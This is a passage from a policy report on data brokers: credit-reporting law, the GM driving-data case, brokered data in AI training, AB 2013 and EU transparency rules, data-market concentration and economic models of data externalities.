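The first two duties let a driver trace the data back two steps, from the insurer to the broker and from the broker to GM. Dahl's 258 pages were a copy of his broker file. The insurer's notice names the broker, but it must also state that the broker did not make the decision and cannot give the reasons for it.

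The right to dispute covers whether the data are accurate or complete, but not how a company got them. A driver who braked hard 20 times has nothing to dispute, even if GM enrolled them through a misleading screen. A correction may also come too late. An employer must give an applicant a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it, but does not have to keep the job open for the 30 days that an investigation may take.

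The Act generally does not cover the price a shop sets for a thermometer, because the shop is not deciding whether somebody qualifies for anything. It also excludes reports that contain only a company's own dealings with its customer. An insurer that scores its policyholders through its own app gets no report from an agency, so it has no agency to name. A broker may also bar buyers from using its data for decisions about insurance or jobs, and treat the data as outside the Act. If a buyer breaks that condition, the person affected may never find out. Federal officials proposed bringing brokers explicitly under the Act but dropped the plan in 2025.

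Being covered by the Act can also free a company from other rules. Gueorguieva and colleagues point out that the Act displaces some of brokers' duties under California's privacy law. California argued in its complaint against GM that this effect is narrow. It said that for a company that supplies data to a reporting agency, federal law displaces only state claims about accuracy and the handling of disputes, and leaves in place the state's requirement to let people opt out of the sale of their data. GM settled, so the case did not test this argument.

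### The European ruling on explanations

European data protection law gives people a broader right to an explanation, which the EU's Court of Justice clarified in February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that such a customer is entitled to a concise, understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to produce the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that a company might instead explain how much the result would have changed if the data had been different.

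A counterfactual explanation exposes mistakes better than a feature-importance score does. If an insurer told a driver that the premium would have been $160 lower with two hard-braking events instead of six, the driver would learn that the file listed six and could dispute that number.

The court also ruled that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court, not the company, then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is involved.

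The explanation still covers only the company's own processing. European law separately entitles people to know where a company got data it did not collect from them, but only if that information is available.

### The case for using brokered data

Some people would be worse off if lenders and insurers could use only what applicants told them. Francis counts fighting fraud and widening access to financial services among the benefits of data brokerage. A lender that knows nothing about an applicant may refuse them or charge more. This particularly affects young people and recent immigrants with short credit histories.

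Evidence from lending supports using more data, but not necessarily data from brokers. In 2019 the CFPB published results from Upstart, an online lender whose model considered education and work history as well as traditional credit information. The model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, and the average interest rate on approved loans was 16% lower. Applicants can supply much of this information themselves, so the results do not show that lenders need data collected without people's knowledge.

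The argument is stronger for fraud. A bank that asks only the applicant cannot catch someone using a stolen identity, because the thief will supply answers that fit. An independent record of where the real person has lived can expose the mismatch. A fraud check can also tolerate more errors than a tenant report, as long as the bank responds to a mismatch by asking for a passport or a phone call instead of refusing the application. If the bank simply refuses, people with inaccurate files are in the same position as the renters in the TransUnion case.

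Car insurers say that driving data also help consumers. Hill (2024) acknowledges in *Is Your Driving Being Secretly Scored?* that tracking could lead to fairer, more personal rates, so a careful 20-year-old might pay less than is usual at that age. An insurers' trade group asked the FTC to remove the five-year ban on sharing GM's data, arguing that the ban would harm consumers, limit competition and burden smaller insurers. A data industry group added that it would deprive drivers of their rights under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. That argument has some merit, because drivers who send data directly to their insurer may have no consumer reporting agency file to inspect or dispute.

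The FTC (2026) replied that GM drivers could still send driving data to their insurers through phone apps and devices in the car, and get the same kind of discount. GM's history supports this, since from 2005 it worked with insurers on voluntary schemes that offered discounts. However, volunteers are likely to be safer drivers than average, so an insurer that relies on them learns little about the people most likely to crash. This may be why insurers want data on everyone. After the ban ends in 2031, GM may supply reporting agencies again, but only with data from drivers who have expressly agreed.

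## Brokered data in the training of AI models

Lawsuits and complaints have exposed how insurers use brokered data. There is newer and much thinner evidence that developers of generative AI (systems such as chatbots that produce text or images) also use it. The best evidence comes from California's data broker registry, which in 2026 began asking brokers whether they had sold data to such developers. Stanford HAI counts 32 that said yes, out of nearly 600 registered brokers.

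### What the 32 brokers reported

According to the legal database CounselStack, each broker has to disclose whether any developer of generative AI bought or otherwise received personal data from it during the previous year. The broker answers yes or no, and does not have to name the buyer, describe the data or give the purpose.

The question covers who the buyer is, not how the buyer uses the data. A broker that sold sales contacts to a chatbot company's marketing department would have to answer yes, even if no model ever processed them. A broker could truthfully answer no if it sold to a reseller that then supplied a developer. The answers in the 2026 registry also cover only 2025, so they omit sales made while developers were building earlier models. The number of brokers whose data have trained a generative model could therefore be well below or well above 32.

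The California Privacy Protection Agency has published a borderline example in which a hypothetical company that tracks people near shops sells data to a start-up. The start-up is designing a chatbot and wants the data for a tool for retailers. The agency asks whether the start-up counts as a developer of generative AI, but leaves brokers to work out the answer.

EPIC's analysis of the registry names nine of the brokers that answered yes. It covers only companies that also reported sales to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, so it leaves out the other 23 or so.

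| Broker | Main business | Data it reported collecting, besides names or contact details and device identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Similarweb | Web traffic statistics | Government ID or Social Security numbers, citizenship, gender identity |
| Clay Labs | Sales contacts | Account logins |
| Meltwater | News and social media monitoring | Gender identity |
| PitchBook | Data on private investment | Gender identity |
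| Brandwatch | Social media monitoring | None listed |
| MaxMind | Locating IP addresses | None listed |
| Moody's | Credit ratings and company data | None listed |
| Warmly | Identifying visitors to business websites | None listed |
| Socialgist | Feeds of posts from forums and social media | None listed, not even contact details |

The last column covers everything the broker collects, which may be more than it sold to AI developers. Similarweb, for example, may have sold them only traffic statistics. Clay and Warmly later told EPIC that their answers about foreign sales were wrong, so their answers about AI may be wrong too.

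Most of the nine deal in online posts or business information. Epsilon, which sells consumer profiles for marketing, also appears in EPIC's analysis but did not report a sale to an AI developer. This is weak evidence that developers want text and business data more than they want lists of likely new parents, though data from the 23 missing brokers could change this conclusion. Daniel Ho, who helped study brokers' compliance in California, says in Stanford HAI's *Companies That Buy and Sell Your Data Are Not Following California's Strict Privacy Laws* (2026) that brokers' disclosures are "far from complete".

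### How personal data reach a model

A developer trains a language model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts text well. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular task. In lookup, often called retrieval, the system fetches a record from a database while answering a question and adds it to the model's input, without changing the weights.

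Web scraping supplies most of the text for the initial training of AI models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports that developers train almost all models on public data, which they take from existing datasets or copy from websites with programs called crawlers. Personal data enter models this way. In 2023 the *Washington Post* analysed C4, a large collection of web text compiled by Google, and found copies of Colorado's and Florida's voter registers, which brokers also use, among its 100 biggest sources. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2020 that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could reproduce a real person's name, email address and phone number from its training text. Crawlers may also have copied profiles from people-search sites, which are brokers that put part of their data on open web pages. In that case the brokers would have made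 no sale to report to California.

Developers also license archives from news publishers and online platforms, and these deals are well documented. Reuters reported in 2024, for example, that Google had agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its users' posts. Wan and colleagues note, however, that little is known about what such contracts contain. Posts on a discussion site can be very personal, but the sale would not appear in most data broker registries because the posts come from the platform's own users.

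Specialist companies such as Scale AI, Turing and Mercor pay people to write, label or correct training examples. These workers generally know that they are producing data for AI, unlike most people whose data brokers hold. Other sellers of training data collect text that people wrote for other purposes. Socialgist, which is listed in California's data broker registry, sells posts by people who have probably never heard of it. For such companies, selling training data and brokering personal data can be the same business. Outsiders do not know how many other sellers of training data get some of their material from brokers.

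Companies have used broker files to build conventional scoring models, as LexisNexis and Verisk did with General Motors' driving data. For generative AI, the registry records sales of data but not how buyers used it. Consumer profiles are probably poor material for initial training, because a model learns language from varied writing, and a hundred million rows of names, postcodes and "likely mover" labels contain very little of it. Fine-tuning is a more plausible use, for example to build a model that writes sales emails or imitates different types of shopper, but this remains a suspicion.

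The best-documented use of broker files in generative AI is looking up people's details. In January 2026 Anthropic announced that users of its assistant Claude could find people's email addresses and phone numbers through Clay, one of the nine brokers in the table. Clay's registry entry does not show whether its "yes" refers to this kind of arrangement.

Lookup is also the easiest use to trace. Suppose an assistant drafts an email offering life insurance to the childless man from the toy shop because a broker's file lists him as a parent. The system can log which record it fetched and which supplier provided it, and the company can correct the record before the next email. If a developer had trained the model on the file instead, the record would have slightly changed a huge number of weights, which the rest of the training data also changed. The developer could not normally show which record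 led to the email, and removing one person's data from the model would be far harder than deleting a row.

### What audits find about training data

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace the origins of AI datasets, published its first large audit in 2023. The group examined more than 1,800 text datasets, many of them popular for fine-tuning, and compared the licence each dataset's creators had chosen with the one listed on the websites where developers download the data. The websites omitted the licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and more than half of the licences they did list were wrong.

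The group later audited nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than 33% had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the content in widely used datasets came from sources that did not allow commercial use. The restrictions had disappeared when the source material was made into datasets, much as limits on the use of location data disappear when the data is resold. The audits covered copyright licences but not consent, and a dataset with an accurate licence can still contain the addresses of people who never agreed to be included.

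The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about the large general-purpose models that chatbots run on. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 items of information, giving one point for each item disclosed. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Twelve of the items concern how the company acquired its data, and five concern the data's properties, such as size and languages.

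| Company | How it acquired data | Properties of the data |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% |

IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer raise the average for data acquisition from 15% to 31%. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data.

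In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score for all 100 items fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Companies did not necessarily disclose that much less, because the researchers replaced or changed all but nine of the items and made some of them stricter. But the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%. The scores apply to models that were current in May 2025, before California's disclosure law took effect.

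Even a perfect score would not show that a company had avoided brokers. The index covers only the five largest sources of licensed data, and a broker's file can describe many people without taking up much space. A file with 200 characters on each of 100 million people takes up about 20 gigabytes. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, which is roughly 60,000 gigabytes of text at four characters per token. The broker's file would make up about 0.03% of such a training set. A company also gets credit for explaining clearly that a contract forbids it to disclose something, and none of the 20 items about data covers whether the data include personal information.

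Publishing a model's weights does not reveal where its training data came from. In August 2026 Mozilla examined 16 notable models that anyone can download. None came with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, expects of open-source AI. But full disclosure is possible. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, training code and data. Developers who license or buy data could rarely do the same, because their contracts would probably forbid republishing it, but they could still list their suppliers.

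### California's disclosure law

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data, and it lists what the documentation must contain. The main requirement applies to free and paid systems released since the start of 2022 and available to Californians (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 3111*).

| What the developer must state | What a reader might learn about a broker |
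|---|---|
| The sources or owners of the datasets | Possibly its name |
| How the datasets serve the system's purpose | Possibly why the developer wanted the data |
| The number of data points, which can be a general range | Little |
| The types of data points | Perhaps that they include contact details |
| Whether copyright, trademarks or patents protect any of the data | Nothing |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | That somebody sold it data |
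| Whether they include personal information | That some of the data describe people |
| Whether they include aggregate consumer information | That some of the data describe groups of consumers |
| Any cleaning or other changes, and the purpose | Perhaps that the developer removed names |
| When the data were collected | How old they are |
| When the developer first used them | Little |
| Whether the developer used synthetic data, which a model generates | Nothing |

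Only the first entry could reveal a broker's name, and the developer can probably avoid including it. The law requires a "high-level" summary but, as Conventus Law points out, doesn't define the term, so a developer might comply by writing "commercial data providers".

The yes-or-no entries are hard to combine unless developers answer them separately for each dataset. Suppose one developer has bought a news archive and scraped a forum full of personal stories, while another has bought consumer profiles from a broker. Both can truthfully state that they purchased some datasets and that some datasets include personal information, so a reader cannot tell from these answers which of them dealt with a broker.

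A developer that buys personal records may be able to report that its training data contains no personal information. The law uses the definition from California's privacy act, which excludes much publicly available information, including details from government records, so a file of names and addresses from property deeds might not count. The law counts testing and fine-tuning as training, but it does not clearly cover a finished model looking up information in a database, which is the most visible use of broker files.

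Compliance with California's AI training data transparency law (AB 2013) is hard to judge. California had not yet enforced the law as of January 2026, according to *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have published summaries, according to *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki. Conventus Law notes that the law contains no compliance mechanism, so AI developers that publish nothing may face few immediate consequences.

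xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law on 29 December 2025, three days before it took effect. It argued that the law forces companies to speak, takes their trade secrets without compensation and is too vague to follow. In early March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while the case continues. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he found that xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. He did see "a distinct possibility" that the company would win, as MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports, but an injunction requires more than that. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional. xAI has appealed, and outside groups were still filing briefs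 in July 2026.

### The European summary

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission published a standard form for these summaries in July 2025, whereas California has none.

| Part of the form | What the developer must give |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The names of the large ones, and a description of the rest |
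| Private data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has any, and the type, such as text or images |
| Private data from other parties, such as data intermediaries | The names of datasets that are publicly known, and a general description of the rest |
| Web data that it scraped | The crawlers, the dates, and the top 10% of website domains by amount of content |
| Data from its users | Which kinds of service the data came from |
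| Synthetic data | Which models generated the data |
| Processing | How it respected copyright holders' refusals and removed illegal content |

A broker's file would come under data from other parties. The developer would have to name the dataset only if its use of that dataset were publicly known, so the summary would rarely reveal a secret sale. A broker's name is more likely to appear among the scraped websites. If a crawler had copied enough pages from a people-search site, the site would be in the top 10% of domains. Listing it would improve on California's law, but the listing depends on the number of pages and not on how sensitive they are. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. Like California's law, the form leaves out databases that a finished model only retrieves information from.

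It is too early to tell how well the European summaries work. The duty to publish them began in August 2025 for new models, but the Commission could not fine companies for violations until August 2026, and developers of older models have until August 2027. Some companies have signed a voluntary code of practice on meeting the Act's requirements for general-purpose models. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher on transparency than other companies, but mostly because they disclosed more about how people use their models rather than about their training data.

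### Why developers withhold the details

Developers' main argument is that their choice of training data is a trade secret. xAI told the court that companies spend a great deal of time and money finding good data, and that California's disclosure law would "eviscerate" trade secret protection, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). The argument has some force, because a rival that knew exactly which datasets a company used, and in what proportions, could save months of experiments. But naming a supplier of personal data reveals much less than that. Commentators have also pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries, which suggests that a company can comply without giving away anything valuable. xAI could reply that those summaries are harmless because they are vague. A law that required companies to name their suppliers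 would be a harder test of the trade secret argument.

Security is another reason not to disclose data sources, because an attacker who knew which websites a developer copies could plant false or malicious text on them before the next crawl. This is a sensible objection to publishing a crawler's schedule or a complete list of small sites. It is a weaker objection to naming brokers, because an attacker would have to get false records into a broker's file and the developer would then have to buy that version.

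Litigation may matter more than either. Copyright holders have sued several developers, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors. A public list of sources would show potential plaintiffs where to look. Wan and colleagues accept that these lawsuits discourage disclosure, but the risk of being sued for using data is a poor reason to keep the public from knowing about it. The Knight Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, which announces a brief supporting California in the xAI case, argues that the companies should not decide what people learn about their systems.

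IBM's perfect score on data shows that a company can disclose its sources, although IBM is unusual because its model is much smaller and cheaper than those of OpenAI or Google, and it sells mainly to businesses. The four companies in the index that focus on business customers earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing the data, computing power and other resources used to build their models. Business customers may be asking for this information because they could be sued if a supplier used data unlawfully. People who use a free chatbot don't have this bargaining power, and the people in a broker's files may not be customers.

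## Why data ownership concentrates and how that blocks scrutiny

Buyers can insist on knowing where data came from only if they can switch to another seller. Switching is becoming harder because a few large groups have bought many of the companies that collect and match personal data, and the biggest platforms collect their own data.

### Who holds the most

Meta and Google get most of their data from people who use their services. In late 2025, more than 3.5 billion people a day used at least one of Meta's apps. In the US government's competition case over Google's search engine, Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that Google handled nearly 90% of American queries in 2020. He also found that Microsoft's Bing would need over 17 years to collect as much user data as Google collects in 13 months.

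The three big credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, get reports from lenders on how people repay their debts. In 2012 the CFPB found that each had files on more than 200 million American adults. Borrowers have no say in which bureaus a lender reports to. The bureaus have expanded into marketing data.

The newest large owners of data brokers are advertising groups, which own the agencies that plan and buy advertisements for brands. Two of them, Publicis of France and Omnicom of the United States, now control some of the best-known brokers.

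| Owner | Main business | Data companies it has bought |
|---|---|---|
| Publicis | Advertising | Epsilon (2019), Lotame (2025), LiveRamp (2026) |
| Omnicom | Advertising | Acxiom, as part of the rival group Interpublic (2025) |
| TransUnion | Credit bureau | eBureau (2017), Neustar (2021) |
| Experian | Credit bureau | Tapad (2020), Audigent (2024) |

Acxiom and LiveRamp were one company until 2018, when Interpublic bought the consumer data business and the Acxiom name, and the rest became LiveRamp. Omnicom completed its purchase of Interpublic, a deal worth over $13 billion, on 26 November 2025, according to Marketing Dive (2025).

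Larger companies have since acquired at least five of the nine brokers in the FTC's 2014 study. The table includes two of them, Acxiom and eBureau. The owner of LexisNexis acquired ID Analytics, Mastercard acquired Recorded Future, and Oracle acquired Datalogix. Reviglio cites Oracle's claim to have data on more than two billion people and to be able to infer over 30,000 attributes for each. Oracle closed its advertising business in September 2024 despite the scale it claimed.

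LiveRamp's main product is RampID, an identifier that advertisers and publishers use in place of email addresses and other details to recognise the same person without showing each other their lists. AdExchanger's *Publicis Acquires LiveRamp In A Major Shakeup For Indie Data Collaboration* describes RampID as the most common shared currency in advertising technology. Publicis closed its purchase of LiveRamp on 2 November 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Publicis acquires LiveRamp, the data hub its agency rivals rely on*) and now owns a service that its competitors' clients depend on.

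### What merger regulators asked for

*FTC clears Publicis’ LiveRamp deal with five years of equal access* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the FTC objected to parts of the deal. The agency's complaint argued that Publicis could give rival agencies' clients worse access to LiveRamp until they switched to Publicis, and that it could see confidential data about companies it does not serve.

Under the proposed order, which the FTC accepted on 19 October 2026, Publicis must give all LiveRamp customers equal treatment for five years and keep its own staff away from their data, but it did not have to sell any business. EconoTimes' *FTC Opens 30-Day Review of Publicis-LiveRamp Deal Safeguards* (2026) reports that an independent firm would check compliance twice a year for two years and annually after that. A customer could also pay for one audit a year of the protections for its own data. The deal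 closed while the public could still comment on the order.

The FTC order protects LiveRamp's customers and competing agencies and data sellers, but it does not help the people whose records LiveRamp matches. It treats "customer identity graphs", the tables that link one person's identifiers, as confidential business information. That is a sensible way to stop Publicis from spying on its rivals, but an auditor could find full compliance with the order even if half the links in those tables were wrong.

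The Omnicom merger got less attention as a data deal. The FTC order addresses advertising boycotts by barring Omnicom from withholding clients' money from publishers over the publishers' political views, unless a client asks it to. Public Knowledge's *FTC’s Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger Misses the Point* criticizes the order for omitting other likely effects on competition, including the consolidation of data. The CMA, Britain's competition regulator, cleared the merger after a first-stage review (*Omnicom / Interpublic merger inquiry*, 2025).

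### Ways to measure concentration

No official statistic gives each company's share of all personal data, and it is hard to see how one could, because a million rows of location data may reveal less about somebody than one medical diagnosis. Analysts use substitute measures, all of which can mislead.

One measure of concentration is the share of an industry that a company serves. An Omnicom executive said that Acxiom works with 90% of the world's credit card issuers and 75% of American retail banks, according to Axios' *Omnicom to lay off 4,000 after IPG deal* (2025). He was promoting the merger, and a bank that "works with" Acxiom may do no more than buy a mailing list from it.

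Revenue is easier to check, but it measures sales rather than data holdings. Rijo reports that LiveRamp's revenue was $813 million in the year to March 2026, including $614 million from subscriptions. The company had only 846 direct subscription customers, although much of the advertising industry uses its identifier.

The number of registered data brokers can rise even as ownership becomes more concentrated. California's registry grew in 2026 while Publicis was buying LiveRamp. A merger need not shorten the list, because a group's subsidiaries can register separately.

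Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of firms' market shares. Four firms with 25% each give 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a monopoly gives 100² = 10,000. The index depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the market. Google might dominate a market for web tracking and have almost no share of one for eviction records. The analyst also has to know which brands share an owner. Researchers usually calculate web trackers' shares from how many sites carry each company's code, which does not show how much data the code collects or what the company does with it.

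### Why large files get larger

An identity company is useful to an advertiser and a publisher only if it recognises the same person in both companies' records. If it knows 40% of the identifiers in each file, and its chances of knowing a person's two identifiers are independent, it can link 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the people the two files share. A competitor that knows 80% can link 64%, or four times as many people with twice the coverage. In practice, people who are easy to recognise in one file are probably easy to recognise in the other, so the competitor would link between two and four times as many.

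Customers have a reason to choose the company with the largest file, even if its links are no more accurate, because accuracy is hard to check.

Data about one person reveal things about others. A broker that knows the incomes of nine households in a street can make a good guess about the tenth, even if the tenth never filled in a form. Economists call this a data externality, because sharing data can harm people other than the person who shares them.

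### A model of two people

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a platform that buys personal data from its users. Each user has data that imperfectly reveal a trait the platform wants to predict. The platform offers each user money or a free service in exchange for the data, and the user accepts or refuses. The platform earns more when it predicts more accurately, but users are worse off when it learns about them, some more than others.

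Suppose a platform has two users, Ann and Ben, whose traits have a correlation of 0.9, perhaps because they are siblings. Before the platform has any data, its uncertainty about each person's trait, measured as a variance, is 1. Each person's data equal their trait plus random noise, which also has a variance of 1. In the model, "leaked information" is the amount by which the data reduce the platform's uncertainty.

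| Data the platform has | Fall in uncertainty about Ann | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's only | 0.50 | 1²/(1 + 1) |
| Ben's only | 0.405 | 0.9²/(1 + 1) |
| Both | 0.627 | 2/(4 − 0.9²) |

If Ben has already shared his data, Ann's data add only 0.627 − 0.405 = 0.222. She has less left to protect, so she will accept a lower price.

In an example with invented prices, the platform gains $100 for each unit of uncertainty it removes about either person. Ann would lose $50 per unit, and Ben, who cares more about privacy, would lose $200. If their traits were unrelated, each person's data would remove half a unit. The platform would buy Ann's data for $25 (50 × 0.5) and gain $50. It would not buy Ben's, because he would want $100 for data worth $50 to the platform. This would be a sensible result, since the only data sold would be worth more to the buyer than to the seller.

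With a correlation of 0.9, the platform buys from both. Ann accepts 50 × 0.222, or about $11, and Ben accepts 200 × 0.222, or about $44. The platform gains $125 from its predictions and keeps $70 after paying them. But Ben loses privacy he values at $125, and Ann loses privacy she values at $31. Overall, the three are $31 worse off than if no one had sold anything.

Ben's decision is still rational. If he refused, Ann's data would still reveal 0.405 about him, costing him $81 with no payment. If he sells, he loses $125 and gets $44, which is the same net loss.

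If Ann and Ben could agree to refuse together, they would both be better off. At $11 and $44, neither would want to sell if the other did not. The model assumes that when several outcomes are possible, the platform gets the one it prefers. This assumption is generous to the platform, but it may be realistic when the users are millions of strangers.

The price falls further as more people share. Suppose Ann is one of a large group in which every pair of traits has a correlation of 0.9. If ten others have shared, her data add 0.033 and she would accept $1.64. If a hundred have, her data add 0.011 and she would accept 55 cents.

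A low price for data does not show that people place little value on privacy. Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse, so breaking up a large platform might not reduce data collection. The researchers consider taxes on data transactions, and propose a trusted intermediary that would remove from each user's data whatever reveals something about other people. Brokers would have little reason to want this service, because information that reveals something about other people is much of what they sell.

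The model explains excessive collection better than concentration. A platform that already has data on a hundred people like Ann can add her for 55 cents. A new competitor with no data would have to offer her $25, though it would also learn much more from her data. The competitor could pay the same low prices if it signed up the whole group at once, but the first people to join have the most to lose, and it has to persuade them before it can offer the others less.

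### When the data affect prices

*The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) models the harm from data collection as the money people lose when a producer learns what they would pay, rather than assuming a fixed dislike of being known. Each consumer has only a rough idea of how much they want a product. An intermediary buys these impressions, shares what it learns with the consumers, and sells it to the producer, who then sets prices.

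Sharing data lets consumers learn from each other, much as a buyer learns from reviews, and so choose better. But it also lets the producer learn how much it can charge. If consumers already know their own tastes well and those tastes are similar, they learn little from each other and the producer learns a lot, so sharing harms them.

The intermediary has to pay each person only for the harm their own data do to them, not for the harm those data do to other people. As the number of consumers grows, each person's contribution to the total shrinks, and the gap widens between what the intermediary pays for the data and what they are worth. When the number of consumers is very large, the intermediary captures the data's whole value.

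If the consumers are alike, the intermediary in this model prefers to sell anonymous, market-wide data. Brokers sell such statistics, but they also sell named profiles. Bergemann and colleagues partly explain the profiles by letting the producer offer different versions of the product. The intermediary then passes on what each person likes but not what they would pay. The model leaves out buyers such as landlords and fraud departments, who need a file on a particular person.

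Both models also assume that somebody asks people for their data and pays them, but brokers usually do neither. Ann could refuse the 55 cents, but the man in the toy shop never learned that anyone was buying. The models therefore probably understate how much data is collected.

### How concentration blocks outside checks

A researcher who wants to examine a large platform usually needs the platform's permission. New York University researchers asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political advertisements Facebook showed them. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, saying they had collected data without authorisation. Researchers also cannot repeat the audit by Venkatadri and colleagues of the traits brokers assign to people, because Facebook has withdrawn the targeting tool they used.

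Companies have also closed the interfaces through which outsiders once downloaded data. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its interface in 2023. In August 2024, Meta shut CrowdTangle, which researchers and journalists used to track how posts spread. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open to approved researchers from universities and non-profit organisations, which excludes most newsrooms. Platforms had good reason to be cautious after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users through an academic's app. But these restrictions also protect the companies from embarrassing findings.

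Even when a company lets researchers use its data, they often have nothing to compare it with. Facebook gave a group of academics a large dataset on what its users did with links. In 2021 it emerged that the data left out about half of the company's American users, those whose political leanings it had not worked out. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed the mistake by comparing the data with a report Facebook had published on its most viewed posts. Without that report, researchers might still be using the faulty data.

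Brokers can be just as hard to examine. In *Pervasive identity surveillance for marketing purposes*, Christl and Toner (2024) analysed LiveRamp's software documentation to study how its RampID processes Europeans' data. Documentation can show how a system should link records, but not how often the links are right. Truthset was able to measure that by checking several companies' files against outside records, but each merger leaves fewer separate files to compare.

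Concentration helps scrutiny in one way, because a regulator can oversee a handful of companies that keep good logs more easily than hundreds of brokers that may not. The European Union has built much of its recent law on this idea.

### Researcher access in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Act has separate rules for public and internal data.

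Qualifying researchers can get a platform's public data, such as posts and view counts, directly from the company. Platforms have been slow to provide it. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made the process too burdensome. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

A researcher who wants a platform's internal data applies to the national regulator where the platform is based, most often Ireland's. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the funding, keep the data secure and publish the results for free. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, arguing either that it does not have the data or that handing them over would endanger security or trade secrets. The regulator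 rules on these objections, so a platform cannot refuse simply by calling something a secret.

This procedure opened on 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. The rules also require platforms to publish an overview of the data they hold, which matters because researchers cannot request a dataset without knowing that it exists.

The right covers only research into "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections, children or fundamental rights, and ways to reduce them. A study of whether a platform's profiles discriminate would probably qualify, but a person could not use the right to find out where a fact in their own profile came from. The Act also applies only to platforms and search engines, so even a broker that sells files on every adult in a country has no equivalent duty.

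### Rules that make platforms share data

Competition law can force a large company to give data to its rivals. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, Google must give other search engines access on fair terms to data on what people search for and click on, with personal data anonymised.

Anonymisation removes much of the value of the search data Google must share. The dataset includes only queries that at least 30 signed-in users have entered, because a rare query can identify the person who typed it. DuckDuckGo, a competing search engine, said in 2024 that this left out about 99% of queries. Small search engines most need data on rare queries, because they already see plenty of common ones. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must share the data, including whether AI chatbot providers may receive it.

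In the American case, Judge Mehta ruled in September 2025 that Google must give qualified competitors some of its search index data and some data on how users interact with results. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or share detailed advertising data. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked him to suspend the data-sharing during the appeal.

These measures are meant to help competitors rather than auditors, and recipients have to protect the data. They also would not create an independent dataset to check Google's against, because a copy contains the same errors as the original. They may still help outsiders indirectly, since researchers could compare Google's results with those of a good search engine that a second company built from the data.

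The Digital Markets Act also requires the largest platforms to give the Commission an independently audited description of how they profile consumers, and to publish an overview. This is closer to what an outside auditor needs, although it describes the techniques rather than any person's profile.

### Would strict rules for brokers help the platforms?

A small shop cannot learn much about the public from its own customers, but Meta and Google can learn a lot from their users. An advertiser that wants to reach new customers can therefore go either to these platforms or to companies that buy data from brokers. If a law makes brokered data scarce or expensive, some of that advertising money will probably move to the platforms. The platforms would also benefit because most American broker laws exempt data that a company collects from its own users.

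New Jersey's law also covers businesses that sell their own customers' data to brokers, but it might not reach platforms such as Facebook and Google. As Bergemann and colleagues point out, these companies sell merchants targeted advertising space rather than users' data, so merchants can benefit from the data without seeing them.

The market for the outside technology that websites use became more concentrated after the EU's main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), followed more than 27,000 popular websites and counted the outside technology companies whose code each one loaded for European visitors. A week after the law took effect, the number had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small companies than large ones, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman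 Index, a measure of market concentration, rose by 17%. Most of the increase came from companies that use personal data, and from the growing relative shares of Google and Facebook.

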